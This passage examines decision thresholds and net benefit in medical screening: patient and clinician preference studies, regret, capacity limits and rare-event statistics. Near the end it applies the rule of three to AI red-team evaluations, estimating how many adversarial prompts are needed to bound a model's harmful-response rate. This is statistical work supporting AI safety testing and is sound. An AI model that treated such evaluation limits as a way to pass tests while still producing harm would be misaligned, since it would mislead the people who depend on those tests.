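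If people had a fixed exchange rate for each condition, their tipping points would have to vary with prevalence. It seems more likely that they reacted to the percentages and that the researchers' conversion produced most of the difference. The design also left little room for any other result, because the smallest increase in false positives offered for cancer was 250 per case, while the largest for polyps was 26. Anyone who traded in both parts of the experiment would therefore appear to value a cancer at roughly ten polyps or more.

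The amounts participants would pay show a similar pattern. For ten more percentage points of sensitivity with no loss of specificity, the median was £201–500 for cancer and £101–200 for polyps. Those ten points give a person a one in 5,000 chance of having an extra cancer found, compared with one in 40 for a polyp. The amounts come to between £1 million and £2.5 million per extra cancer found, and £4,000 to £8,000 per extra polyp. Boone and colleagues interpret the higher amount for cancer as a sign that people value finding it more. Participants may also have chosen an amount for "10% better" without much regard to how many cases that would find.

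At the stated risk of one in 500, 2,250 needless colonoscopies would cause 4.5 perforations, and the patients' median number would cause 8.5. That is a lot of harm to accept for finding one cancer, especially as the researchers had explained that early detection doesn't always lead to a cure. But accepting it isn't absurd, because most people survive a perforation and many would fear an undetected cancer more.

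A more serious problem appears when we add an option that the experiment left out, colonoscopy for everyone. If colonoscopy misses nothing, the results for 5,000 people are:

| Policy | Cancers found | Needless colonoscopies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scan | 8.5 | 250 |
| Enhanced scan, specificity 10% | 9.5 | 4,491 |
| Colonoscopy for everyone | 10 | 4,990 |

Compared with the standard scan, colonoscopy for everyone finds 1.5 more cancers and causes about 4,740 more needless colonoscopies, or 3,160 per extra cancer. A patient who would accept 4,250 needless colonoscopies per extra cancer should therefore want to skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. Hoessly's condition for beating "treat all" gives the same result, because the risk of cancer after a negative standard scan is 0.032%, which is above the patient's implied threshold of 0.024%.

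Nobody with a consistent exchange rate would prefer the enhanced scan at 10% specificity if all three policies were available. Below 3,160 the standard scan is better, and above it colonoscopy for everyone is better. Choosing the enhanced scan wasn't irrational when the only alternative was the standard one. But the patients' median of 4,250 implies support for colonoscopy for everyone, which the researchers never asked them about. It would be worth asking before using that median in a net benefit calculation. The professionals' median of 1,250 doesn't imply support for that policy.

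### People who never trade

Non-traders accept any number of false positives offered, so their answers give no finite ratio. In the cancer questions, 47 of the 122 participants at first chose the enhanced scan even at its lowest specificity. The researchers then showed them extra slides about the potential harms, and 16 (34%) changed their minds. Boone and colleagues count 30 participants (25%) as persistent non-traders. They included 38% of the patients and 6% of the professionals, and were older and less educated than the others.

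Responses to the slides show that some initial refusals to trade were not settled values. But only people who had accepted the most false positives saw the slides. Nobody who had rejected the enhanced scan early saw corresponding slides about the consequences of a missed cancer, so the extra information could only lower the exchange rate. Some participants may also have felt that the interviewer wanted a different answer.

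The same research group then studied cancers outside the bowel, which a CT scan can also reveal. In *Detection of Extracolonic Pathologic Findings with CT Colonography*, Plumb, Boone and colleagues (2014) interviewed or surveyed 52 patients and 50 professionals. Participants chose between a scan that showed only the bowel and one that also showed other organs. The wider scan found one curable cancer per 600 people but caused up to 599 false positives. In one experiment a false positive led to more imaging, and in the other it led to a biopsy, endoscopy or surgery.

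| Median false positives accepted per extra cancer | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Leading to more imaging | More than 599 | 240 |
| Leading to an invasive procedure | More than 599 | 30 |

For imaging, 61 of the 102 participants never gave up the wider scan. They may still have weighed harms against benefits. Someone who would accept up to 1,000 extra scans to find a curable cancer has a limit, but with one cancer per 600 people there can be at most 599 false positives, so this person would give the same answers as someone with no limit.

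Twenty-four people, all but one of them patients, also kept choosing the wider scan through the last question of the invasive experiment. In that question, the chance of dying from the unnecessary procedures was one in 600, equal to the chance of finding a cancer. Even if every cancer found meant a life saved, the wider scan would save no lives on balance, and nearly everyone would have an unnecessary procedure. Plumb and colleagues report that many patients could not give up the belief that early diagnosis is always better. Others said they couldn't live with the uncertainty of an unexplained abnormality, though the narrower scan would never have revealed one.

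The professionals' answers are easier to believe, because they accepted eight times as many false positives when the consequence was a scan instead of an invasive procedure. But similar professionals in the earlier study accepted 1,250 needless colonoscopies per cancer, about 40 times as many as the 30 invasive procedures here. Half of the invasive procedures were surgical, which explains some of the difference. The two studies' questions also used different chances of finding a cancer, one in 5,000 and one in 600. As with the polyps, people may have responded mainly to the percentages.

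### Why do patients accept more than professionals?

Patients accepted at least 3.4 times as many false positives as professionals in the first study, and at least 20 times as many in the invasive part of the second. Plumb and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to professionals' medical knowledge. They also mention age, since all the professionals were under 55 and nearly all the patients were in their sixties. Professionals might accept more false positives as their own risk of cancer rises.

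The two groups in the second study also answered different questions. Patients chose a test for themselves or for a close friend or relative, while professionals chose one for a screening programme. A patient faces at most one needless procedure from the scan, but someone planning a programme has to consider hundreds, along with the staff and money they require. Patients in England's National Health Service don't pay directly for follow-up tests, and neither study asked them to consider the cost.

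Boone and colleagues leave open whose values should count. Clinicians understand the tests best, but patients undergo them and society pays for them. For some decisions, patients and professionals give different answers but would make the same choice. In practice, about 7% to 11% of people need more tests because of something a scan shows outside the bowel, and 1% to 2% need an invasive one. The median rates that professionals would accept were 40% and 5%, so the typical professional would accept the scan, as would the typical patient.

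### Could the preference be sincere?

Someone who accepts thousands of false positives may understand the question and want to avoid missing a cancer. Brewer (2007) describes an American survey in which 98% of adults who recalled a false positive on a cancer screening test were still glad they had been tested. In *Women's experiences of age-related discontinuation from mammography screening*, interviewers told older women that the harms of screening increase with age and the benefits decrease. The women didn't dispute this but still wanted to continue screening. Four had had false positives.

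This evidence makes it hard to dismiss high tolerance as ignorance of what a false positive is like, but it is incomplete, because Brewer also notes that only half of women with abnormal mammograms know they had a false positive. Women can also be glad they were tested and still be harmed by a false alarm. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes two European studies in which women with false positives reported worse psychological and social effects than women with negative results, even three years later. In an American study, the extra anxiety had gone within a year.

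A sincere answer also doesn't necessarily give a ratio. The women in the interviews concluded that the benefits outweighed the harms however large the harms were. Taken literally, this means a threshold of zero, at which no test can improve on treating everyone. A screening service can respect the women's wish for screening by offering it, but can't use that wish to choose between two scans with different error rates.

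### What the newer experiments add

In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025), Hall, Spencer and colleagues asked 250 women in England and Wales to choose 12 times between two hypothetical tests and no screening. The tests differed in deaths from ovarian cancer, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The women would accept 205 false positives to avoid one death. They had been told that about 3% of false positives lead to unnecessary surgery, so they would accept about six unnecessary operations per death avoided. In an earlier breast-screening experiment by Sicsic and colleagues, women would accept 48 false positives to avoid one death.

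The same women would accept 2.59 false negatives per death avoided, which implies about 79 false positives per false negative. Because deaths were a separate attribute, this figure covers only what women dislike about a false negative apart from any death it causes. The full exchange rate for a missed cancer would also include 205 multiplied by the probability that finding the cancer prevents a death.

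These women were also less in favor of screening than the paper suggests. It reports that they chose "no screening" in 10% of tasks (929 of 9,000). But 250 women with 12 tasks each make 3,000 tasks. The 9,000 counts each task's three options separately, so the correct share is 31%.

In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 1,018 people in the UK to make similar choices about an unnamed cancer. The paper doesn't give an exchange rate, but its measures of each attribute's importance imply about 130 false positives per death prevented in one of its two samples and 155 in the other.

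But few participants seem to have used such a rate. About two-thirds belonged to groups that would very probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. Only about a quarter clearly weighed benefits against harms, so an average across both kinds of people describes neither.

The model also predicted real behaviour poorly for some programmes. It predicted that 9% to 50% of people would accept breast screening, but 70% do in England. Dennison and colleagues note that real decisions also depend on things the experiment left out, such as attitudes to the health service. The experiment included no checks on whether participants understood the choices, and most found the task difficult.

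Comparing the answers with the questions raises another doubt:

| Study and unit of benefit | False positives per unit of benefit on offer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues, patients: one more bowel cancer found | 250 to 4,250 | 4,250 or more |
| Plumb and colleagues, patients, invasive tests: one more cancer found outside the bowel | 1 to 599 | More than 599 |
| Hall and colleagues: one ovarian cancer death avoided | 33 to 400 | 205 |
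| Dennison and colleagues: one cancer death avoided | 29 to 167 | About 130 and 155 |

(For the last two studies, the ranges compare screening with no screening, where screening prevents any deaths.)

People accepted fewer false positives per life saved than per cancer found, the opposite of what one would expect. The cancers and follow-up tests differ, so this comparison can't prove that the range offered determined the answers, but an example from the systematic review also suggests that it had an influence. Over 60% of 1,018 European women accepted a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, which is only about seven false positives per cancer. They might have accepted far more if the researchers had offered it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different ranges for the same disease and seeing whether their exchange rates change.

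The wording of error rates can also make a ratio ambiguous. Dennison, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis*, found that 1,202 UK adults gave priority to sensitivity when choosing between ways of assessing cancer risk. The researchers described underestimates as affecting, for example, five of every 100 people assessed, and converted this to a sensitivity of 95%. But sensitivity is a share of the people who really are at high risk, not of everyone assessed. If participants took the description literally, their trade-off is already an exchange rate between the two errors. If they thought of sensitivity and specificity, the trade-off would have to be multiplied by the odds against being at high risk, which could change it many times over.

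Research on AI in screening has so far avoided this difficulty by not asking about the two errors separately. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose between programmes that used AI in different ways. Participants preferred more accurate AI but disliked programmes that relied on AI alone or used it to decide which scans a specialist should see. To make up for AI deciding which scans a specialist sees, they would need their results 21 days sooner, but the usual wait is only two weeks.

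Pearce and colleagues described accuracy as the share of radiologists the AI outperformed, from 75% to 100%, because this is easier to understand than sensitivity and specificity. But an AI could outperform a radiologist by missing fewer cancers or by recalling fewer healthy women. The experiment doesn't show how many extra recalls women would accept for one more cancer found, so a screening service couldn't use it to set the AI's cut-off.

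## When does a stated threshold fail to measure the ratio of harms?

The formula t = H/(H + B) describes a narrow kind of decision. Someone chooses between two actions, acting brings every true case the same benefit B and everyone else the same harm H, and only the expected outcomes for the person concerned matter. If any of this is untrue, people can answer the threshold question honestly and t/(1 − t) will still give the wrong ratio. (Miscalibration is a separate problem, since it affects a model's predictions and not the respondent's answer.)

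### Cases that don't benefit equally

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, express the threshold in quantities that a clinical trial can estimate. Let M be the harm that the disease does without treatment, RRR the relative risk reduction (the share of that harm the treatment prevents), and h the harm of the treatment itself. Treating someone with the disease prevents RRR × M but costs h, so B = RRR × M − h. For someone without the disease, H = h. The sum H + B is then RRR × M, and

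t = h/(RRR × M)

Halving the treatment's effect therefore doubles the threshold. For the heart drug described earlier, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%, and the exchange rate would fall from 9 to 4. Halving M, the severity of the disease, also doubles the threshold.

The trouble starts when one threshold has to cover true cases that differ. Suppose half of all high-grade prostate cancers grow fast and half grow slowly. Finding a fast-growing one is worth 15 needless biopsies and finding a slow-growing one is worth 3. The average is 9, so a doctor who can't tell them apart beforehand gives a threshold of 10%. Now compare two tests on 1,000 men:

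| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing cancers found | 30 | 10 |
| Slow-growing cancers found | 10 | 30 |
| Needless biopsies | 90 | 90 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Actual benefit, measured in needless biopsies | 390 | 150 |

Net benefit values both tests at 270 needless biopsies, which is too low for test A and too high for test B.

One remedy is to define the outcome more narrowly, as prostate researchers do when they predict high-grade cancer instead of any cancer. Another is to give different groups their own thresholds. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) multiply each group's net benefit by the treatment's effectiveness in that group, and also let the threshold vary between groups. This second remedy works only for groups a doctor can identify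 in advance, such as age groups, and not for tumours whose growth rate nobody knows until after the biopsy.

Variation in benefit doesn't always change the choice of model. In their paper on continuous net benefit, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared two cardiovascular models for prescribing statins. Because statins work less well in some people than in others, they assumed that people's thresholds varied around 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The more detailed model was better by 0.7 true positives per 100 people, the same as when everyone had a threshold of 10%. But the calculation assumes that each model is equally accurate for people with high and low thresholds, so it would miss a difference like the one between tests A and B.

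### Counting a harm twice

The formula separates the chance of having a disease from the value of treatment to someone who has it, but a respondent can easily mix them up. Suppose a man has a 10% risk of high-grade cancer, the harm of a needless biopsy is 0.05, and the benefit of finding a cancer is 0.45. When asked how much he would gain from a biopsy if he had cancer, he thinks that he probably doesn't have it and answers 0.045, a tenth of the true figure. His threshold then comes out at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or 53%, instead of 10%, because he has counted the low probability twice.

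Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that researchers make a related mistake when they define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent. Their example is rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. In a trial among people who had already had a clot, 7.1% of those on placebo had another within 6 to 12 months, compared with 1.3% of those on rivaroxaban, a relative risk reduction of 81.2%. The paper puts the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8% and first assumes that a bleed is as bad as a clot. With M = 7.1%, the threshold is

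t = 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071) = 83%

No guideline requires anything like this degree of certainty. The mistake is to treat 83% as a threshold for the risk of another clot, when that risk is already in the formula as M. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead define the disease as the predisposition to clots, which everyone in the trial had. They set its probability to 1 and solve for the value of M at which treatment breaks even:

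M threshold = h/RRR = 0.048/0.812 = 5.9%

The average patient's risk of 7.1% is above this, so the average patient should take the drug.

Someone with an 83% chance of having the predisposition has a 0.83 × 7.1% = 5.9% chance of another clot, so the two thresholds describe the same trade-off in terms of different events. The new threshold can never be higher than the old one, but a lower threshold doesn't mean a greater willingness to treat. Confusing the two greatly changes the ratio, because 83% implies an exchange rate of 0.2 and 5.9% implies 16.

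The paper suggests that this confusion may explain why doctors' behaviour departs from the theory. It could explain cases where the calculated threshold is absurdly high. But critics have mostly complained that calculated thresholds are too low, as the paper acknowledges, and the correction lowers them further. In the tuberculosis studies, for example, the correction could only widen the gap between calculated and intuitive thresholds.

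Djulbegovic and colleagues also adjust for patients' values. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. They consider the resulting range of 0.3% to 5.9% consistent with clinical guidelines. That seems generous, since the guidelines' cut-offs are five-year risks of 3%, 15% and 30%. An interviewer can avoid most of these problems by naming the event and the period, and by asking what treatment is worth to someone who would certainly have the event without it.

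### Regret and intuition

Minimising expected regret leads to the same choices as maximising net benefit only if regret is proportional to the loss. In regret theory, which *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* presents as an alternative to expected utility, people feel regret or "rejoicing" when they compare what they chose with what they gave up, and large regrets may count disproportionately. Suppose a person thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. If their regret grows with the square of the loss, their threshold will be 1.2% instead of 10%, and converting it back to a harm-benefit ratio would give 1:81 instead of 1:9.

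A doctor might also settle for any choice whose regret is tolerable, an idea that Djulbegovic and three co-authors proposed in 1999 as "acceptable regret". In the biopsy example, the expected regret of leaving a man alone is his risk multiplied by 0.45. A doctor who can tolerate an expected regret of 0.09 will leave men alone until their risk reaches 0.09/0.45, or 20%. This calculation doesn't include the harm of a biopsy, so the 20% doesn't measure the ratio of harm to benefit. The same doctor could also tolerate a biopsy at any risk, because the expected regret of a needless one is never more than 0.05. Two doctors with the same values and tolerance could therefore have thresholds of 20% and zero if the first normally waits and the second normally does biopsies.

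Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, combine deliberate calculation with fast, emotional intuition. In their model, γ is the weight of intuition, from 0 to 1, and H′ and B′ are the regret that a doctor would feel over a needless treatment and a missed one. Their formula for the threshold simplifies to

t = H/(H + B) × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (H′ − B′)/H]

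Suppose H = 0.05 and B = 0.45 as before, H′ = 0.05 and B′ = 0.25, and intuition has a weight of 0.2. Deliberation alone gives a threshold of 10%. Regret alone gives 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. The combined threshold is 5%, which is lower than both.

This happens because intuition, in the model, favours whichever action avoids the larger regret, regardless of the probability of cancer, and this doctor would regret a missed cancer more. The combined threshold implies an exchange rate of 19, though the doctor's deliberate judgement gives 9 and the regret ratings give 5. If the weight of intuition rises to a third, the threshold reaches zero and the doctor biopsies everyone. If the doctor relies on intuition alone, a diagnostic test can't affect the decision.

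If doctors decide this way, their thresholds don't measure a ratio of harms. The model's better fit in the 2014 physician experiment by Djulbegovic and colleagues is at best suggestive evidence that they do, and a model can describe doctors' choices well even if those choices are poor.

In the paper that introduced the regret scales, Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that rational decisions should reflect intuitions about good decisions as well as formal principles. For patients, this gives some reason to respect regret as a value rather than remove it as a bias. If a man would lie awake for years after declining a biopsy, his distress is a real harm, and an analysis that left it out would underestimate the benefit of having the biopsy.

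But regret also depends on what people find out. A man who takes statins for ten years and has no heart attack never learns whether he needed them, while a man who declines them and has a heart attack knows that he might have avoided it. Regret therefore tends to favour treatment even when the harms are equal. A doctor's regret is a further problem because it isn't a harm to the patient.

It seems right to count a patient's regret if it persists after a clear explanation of the consequences, and to count it only once, as part of B or H. A doctor's regret should not affect the patient's ratio. Since the two are hard to separate in an interview, researchers could calculate the threshold with and without regret and check whether the choice of model changes.

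### Lawsuits and other people's health

Doctors may also lower their thresholds to protect themselves from malpractice claims. In *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, Quinn, Chung and colleagues (2020) examined 519,724 emergency visits for fainting. Doctors admitted 19% of the lower-risk patients, and the admission rate was seven percentage points higher for every additional malpractice claim per 100,000 people. The study is cross-sectional, so places with more claims may differ in other ways. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* describes the direct evidence on defensive medicine as mixed, with results depending on how researchers measure the legal climate.

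In the survey for *Defensive Medicine in an Emergency Department*, 38.3% of doctors gave fear of malpractice claims as their reason for ordering a blood test for heart damage in patients without cardiac symptoms. More than half thought doctors would order fewer of these tests if they didn't have to worry about lawsuits.

Concern for other people can also lower a threshold. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* includes contagiousness among the reasons for treating tuberculosis at a lower probability. A doctor who treats early may protect the patient's family as well as the patient.

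A threshold alone doesn't show the motives behind it. Suppose two doctors have patients with a harm-benefit ratio of 1:9, which gives a threshold of 10%. One doctor adds 10 units to the benefit of acting because a missed case could lead to a lawsuit. The other adds 10 units because treatment would prevent infections in other people. Both now have a threshold of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A public health service should probably use the second doctor's threshold, but no patient has a reason to accept the first doctor's. An interviewer could also ask each doctor what threshold they would use if nobody could sue and nobody else could catch the disease.

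### When capacity sets the cut-off

A clinic that can't treat everyone above the threshold has to raise its cut-off, whatever its doctors think about harm. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer screening, where British and American programmes offer a CT scan to people with a risk of 1.5% or more. In their data, this cut-off selected about 4.8% of people. If a programme can scan only 3% or 1%, its cut-off has to be higher, even though the harm of a scan and the danger of lung cancer haven't changed.

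A shortage of biopsies lowers the net benefit of using the earlier prostate biopsy model. At a threshold of 5%, the model selected 250 of 1,000 men, who had a 28% risk of high-grade cancer, for a net benefit of 0.061. If the clinic can do only 100 of these biopsies, it will find 28 cancers and do 72 needless procedures, so the net benefit falls to 0.028 − 0.072/19 = 0.024. The weight on a false positive is still 1/19, because the shortage doesn't change how harmful a needless biopsy is. An observer who saw the clinic turn away men with a 28% risk, and concluded that its threshold was higher than that, would infer an exchange rate below 2.6 instead of 19.

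Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable under such limits "realized net benefit". One of their examples is a hospital with only three free intensive care beds. If it can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives then carry a higher penalty.

A shortage can even make it best to flag more people than the usual cut-off would. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, consider 100 people whose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person requests a service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if an algorithm flags them, and the service chooses at random among those who ask. If the algorithm flags the 40 people at highest risk, the service can expect 30 requests. With 40 places, the algorithm should flag 60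 people to fill them. With 10 places, it should flag only 30, because flagging more would let people at lower risk take places from those at higher risk.

Since the risks are evenly spread, flagging 60 people means a cut-off of 40%, and flagging 30 means a cut-off of 70%. Read as threshold probabilities, these cut-offs would imply harm-benefit ratios of about 0.7 and 2.3 for the same people and the same service, but neither measures harm.

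One adjustment matters much more than the other. With 40 places, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the expected number of true cases served from 21 to 26. With 10 places, flagging 30 people instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. The choice of cut-off can make a larger difference in practice. In a simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used cut-offs achieved up to 40% less than the best cut-off.

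A cut-off set by limited capacity can still reflect harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) points out that where waiting lists are long, a false positive delays treatment for patients who need it, so it should be counted as more harmful. In the clinic with 100 biopsies, every man who has one takes the place of another man with a 28% risk. Counting that loss as a harm raises the threshold to 28%, and the formula works again. But the threshold then depends on the length of the queue, and it would drop back to 5% if the clinic hired enough staff. A researcher who asks doctors for thresholds in an overstretched hospital may therefore mistake the effects of short staffing for the doctors' values.

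Scarcity also raises a question of fairness that a harm-benefit ratio can't settle. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited lung scans to 3% of people, they could choose cut-offs that favoured either the whole population or its most deprived fifth. Across the best available combinations of cut-offs, the benefit to the whole population varied by only 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. (One unit is the difference between a person without lung cancer and a person with untreated lung cancer.) A programme's organisers might reasonably choose a lower cut-off for deprived areas without believing that a scan is less harmful there.

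### More than two outcomes or actions

The question "At what risk would you treat?" has no single answer if a disease has several grades that each need a different treatment. For example, a child with some dehydration may need only fluids by mouth, while a child with severe dehydration may need a drip. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) splits the decision into two yes-or-no questions: whether the patient has any dehydration, and whether it is severe. Each question has its own thresholds and decision curve.

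To get one score for a model, they divide each net benefit by the prevalence of the outcome, so that a perfect model scores 1. They average the results over the thresholds that clinicians might hold, and then average the results for the two questions using "importance weights". By this measure, two models developed with patients in Bangladesh, one for children under five and one for older patients, did better than the World Health Organization's algorithms and better than treating everyone or no one.

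The importance weights can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 0.6 for detecting any dehydration and 0.3 for severe dehydration, and another scores 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights they tie at 0.45. If severe dehydration has two-thirds of the weight, the second model scores higher, 0.47 to 0.40, and if it has one-third, the first does, 0.50 to 0.43. Dividing by prevalence makes the weights harder to choose, because a score of 0.5 no longer reflects whether the condition affects 2% of patients or 40%. Whoever sets the weights has to consider how common each grade is as well as how serious.

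Some risk scores inform too many actions to list. A doctor may use a patient's cardiovascular risk to decide on lifestyle advice, statins, blood pressure drugs and more frequent check-ups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show that the net benefits of two actions that don't affect each other can't simply be added, because each is measured in units of its own treatment's benefit. If a lifestyle programme does half as much good as statins for a true case, the total is the net benefit for statins plus half the net benefit for the programme.

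Continuous net benefit extends this sum to an unbroken range of actions, each with its own threshold. It adds up

w(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)]

over all thresholds t, where TP(t) and FP(t) are true and false positives per person. The weight w(t) is 1/(1/B + 1/H), and the smaller of the two quantities largely determines it. Suppose that preventive heart treatments bring a true case between 5 and 15 years of healthy life and cost a false positive between 0.1 and 1 year. With a harm of 1 year, tripling the benefit from 5 to 15 raises the weight by only an eighth, from 0.83 to 0.94. With a benefit of 10 years, raising the harm from 0.1 to 1 makes the weight about nine times as large.

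The thresholds alone aren't enough to determine these weights. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine two groups with thresholds of 10% and 11%, though a diagnosis hardly matters to one group and is a matter of life and death for the other.

In an example from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, a detailed cardiovascular model scored 8.2 true positives per 100 people for lifestyle advice and general management, and a simpler model scored 7.7. The decision curves also favoured the detailed model, so the new measure mainly added an estimate of how much better it was. The researchers recommend using the measure alongside decision curves, because a single average can hide that one model is better for prescribing statins and another for giving advice.

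## What changes when the harm is rare and the ratio runs to thousands?

Doctors' thresholds for biopsies and drugs are mostly above 1%, but the patients in the bowel cancer study by Boone and colleagues gave answers that implied a threshold of about 0.024%. When the threshold t is this small, 1 − t is almost 1, so the exchange rate, (1 − t)/t, is about 1/t. A threshold of 0.1% means accepting 999 false positives for one more true positive, and a threshold of 0.01% means accepting 9,999. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point therefore changes the exchange rate tenfold. At a threshold of 10%, the same difference would only change it from 9 to 8.9.

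Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Among a million people, the test finds 90 of the 100 cases and flags 99,990 people who don't have the condition. The table gives net benefit as true positives per million people:

| Threshold probability | Exchange rate | Use the test | Treat all | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 89 | 90 | 0 |
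| 0.01% | 9,999 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | −10 | −901 | 0 |

Each policy is best in one row. Someone whose real threshold is 0.01% but who states 0.1% would wrongly conclude that nobody should use the test.

### What a linear axis hides

Researchers normally space thresholds evenly along the horizontal axis of a decision curve. On a 20-centimetre axis running from 0 to 20%, all three rows of the table would fall within the first millimetre. Some published curves don't go that low. The one in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* starts at 5%, so it has no exchange rate above 19.

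A logarithmic threshold axis gives every tenfold change about the same width. The best choice is the log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)), because it is the logarithm of the harm-benefit ratio. Between thresholds of 0.01% and 50%, the step from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up 0.2% of a linear axis and 25% of a log-odds axis. The vertical axis needs rescaling too, because net benefit can't exceed the prevalence, which is only 0.0001 in this example. Dividing net benefit by the prevalence gives a score with a maximum of 1, and the test then scores 0.80 at a threshold of 0.01% and −0.10 at 0.1%.

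Flores and colleagues show that changing the axis also changes what an average over thresholds measures. Let R(t) be half the Brier loss at threshold t. With evenly spaced thresholds, the area under the curve of R(t) is half the Brier score. With evenly spaced log-odds, it is the log loss, a standard measure for training machine-learning models:

log loss = ∫ R(t)/[t(1 − t)] dt

Dividing by t(1 − t) gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so log loss is more sensitive to how a model performs when one kind of error is thousands of times worse than the other. But log loss also includes thresholds that nobody holds, such as 99.99%. Flores and colleagues therefore offer a version limited to a plausible range of thresholds, as they do for the Brier score.

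The lower limit of that interval matters a great deal on a logarithmic scale. If researchers extended an interval of 0.1% to 10% down to 0.001%, the added thresholds would receive about half of the total weight, compared with 1% on a linear scale. The lower limit also can't be zero, so this average excludes people who would accept any number of false positives.

### How many cases without an event are enough?

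Under Hoessly's condition, a model beats treating everyone only if the event rate among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01%, researchers would have to show that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged people have the event. Finding no events in a sample is weak evidence of this unless the sample is very large.

If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. After 100 operations without a death, the upper bound on the risk of death is still 3%. For an upper bound of one in 10,000, a surgeon would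 need 30,000 operations without a death.

Even 30,000 cases will often be too few. If the true risk were one in 20,000, well below the limit, the chance of seeing no events in 30,000 cases would be only 22%. A single event would raise the number of cases needed to about 47,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which researchers send adversarial prompts to an AI model and count the harmful responses. One common set has 520 prompts, so a result with no harmful responses gives an upper bound of about 0.58%. Kaur then asks how much such a result should change the odds that the model has a given harm rate p instead of half that rate. With no harmful responses, the odds are multiplied by

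[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts, the multipliers are:

| Harm rate p, compared with half of p | No harmful responses | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Suppose we test a model on 500 prompts to judge whether its rate of harmful responses is 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no harmful responses is strong evidence for 0.5%. Even one harmful response favours 0.5%, because we would expect about five at 1%. If the two rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, seeing no harmful responses tells us almost nothing, while seeing one nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. It would take about 46,000 prompts without a harmful response to reduce those odds tenfold.

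These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent, so thousands of near-copies of one prompt wouldn't count as thousands of trials. The prompts also have to resemble real use for the result to be evidence about the harm rate in practice.

Harder tests can provide more evidence per trial. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it drew no harmful response from a model, the odds that the model is unsafe would fall ninefold, as much as after about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response at a harm rate of 0.1%. But researchers would need to know both percentages, because a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

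*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the risk can lead to poor decisions later, and recommends using all the available information about the risk instead. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 0.1% has seen 1,000 patients without an event. The upper bound is 0.3%, so a doctor who used it as the estimate would treat everyone, even if everything known about the disease suggested a risk of one in a million.

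*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three can similarly distort comparisons between treatments if people mix methods. An operation with no deaths in 100 patients would get a risk of 3%, while one with a single death in 100 would get the observed 1%, so the operation with the better record would look three times as dangerous.

### Sensitivity and calibration need true cases

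A test set with few true cases gives only a rough estimate of how often a model misses one, even if it has many harmless cases. If the set contains ten true cases and the model catches nine, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the model catches 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. But at a prevalence of one in 10,000, researchers would have to examine about a million people to find 100 true cases.

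Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give a formula for the number of people needed:

n = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/(SE² × prevalence)

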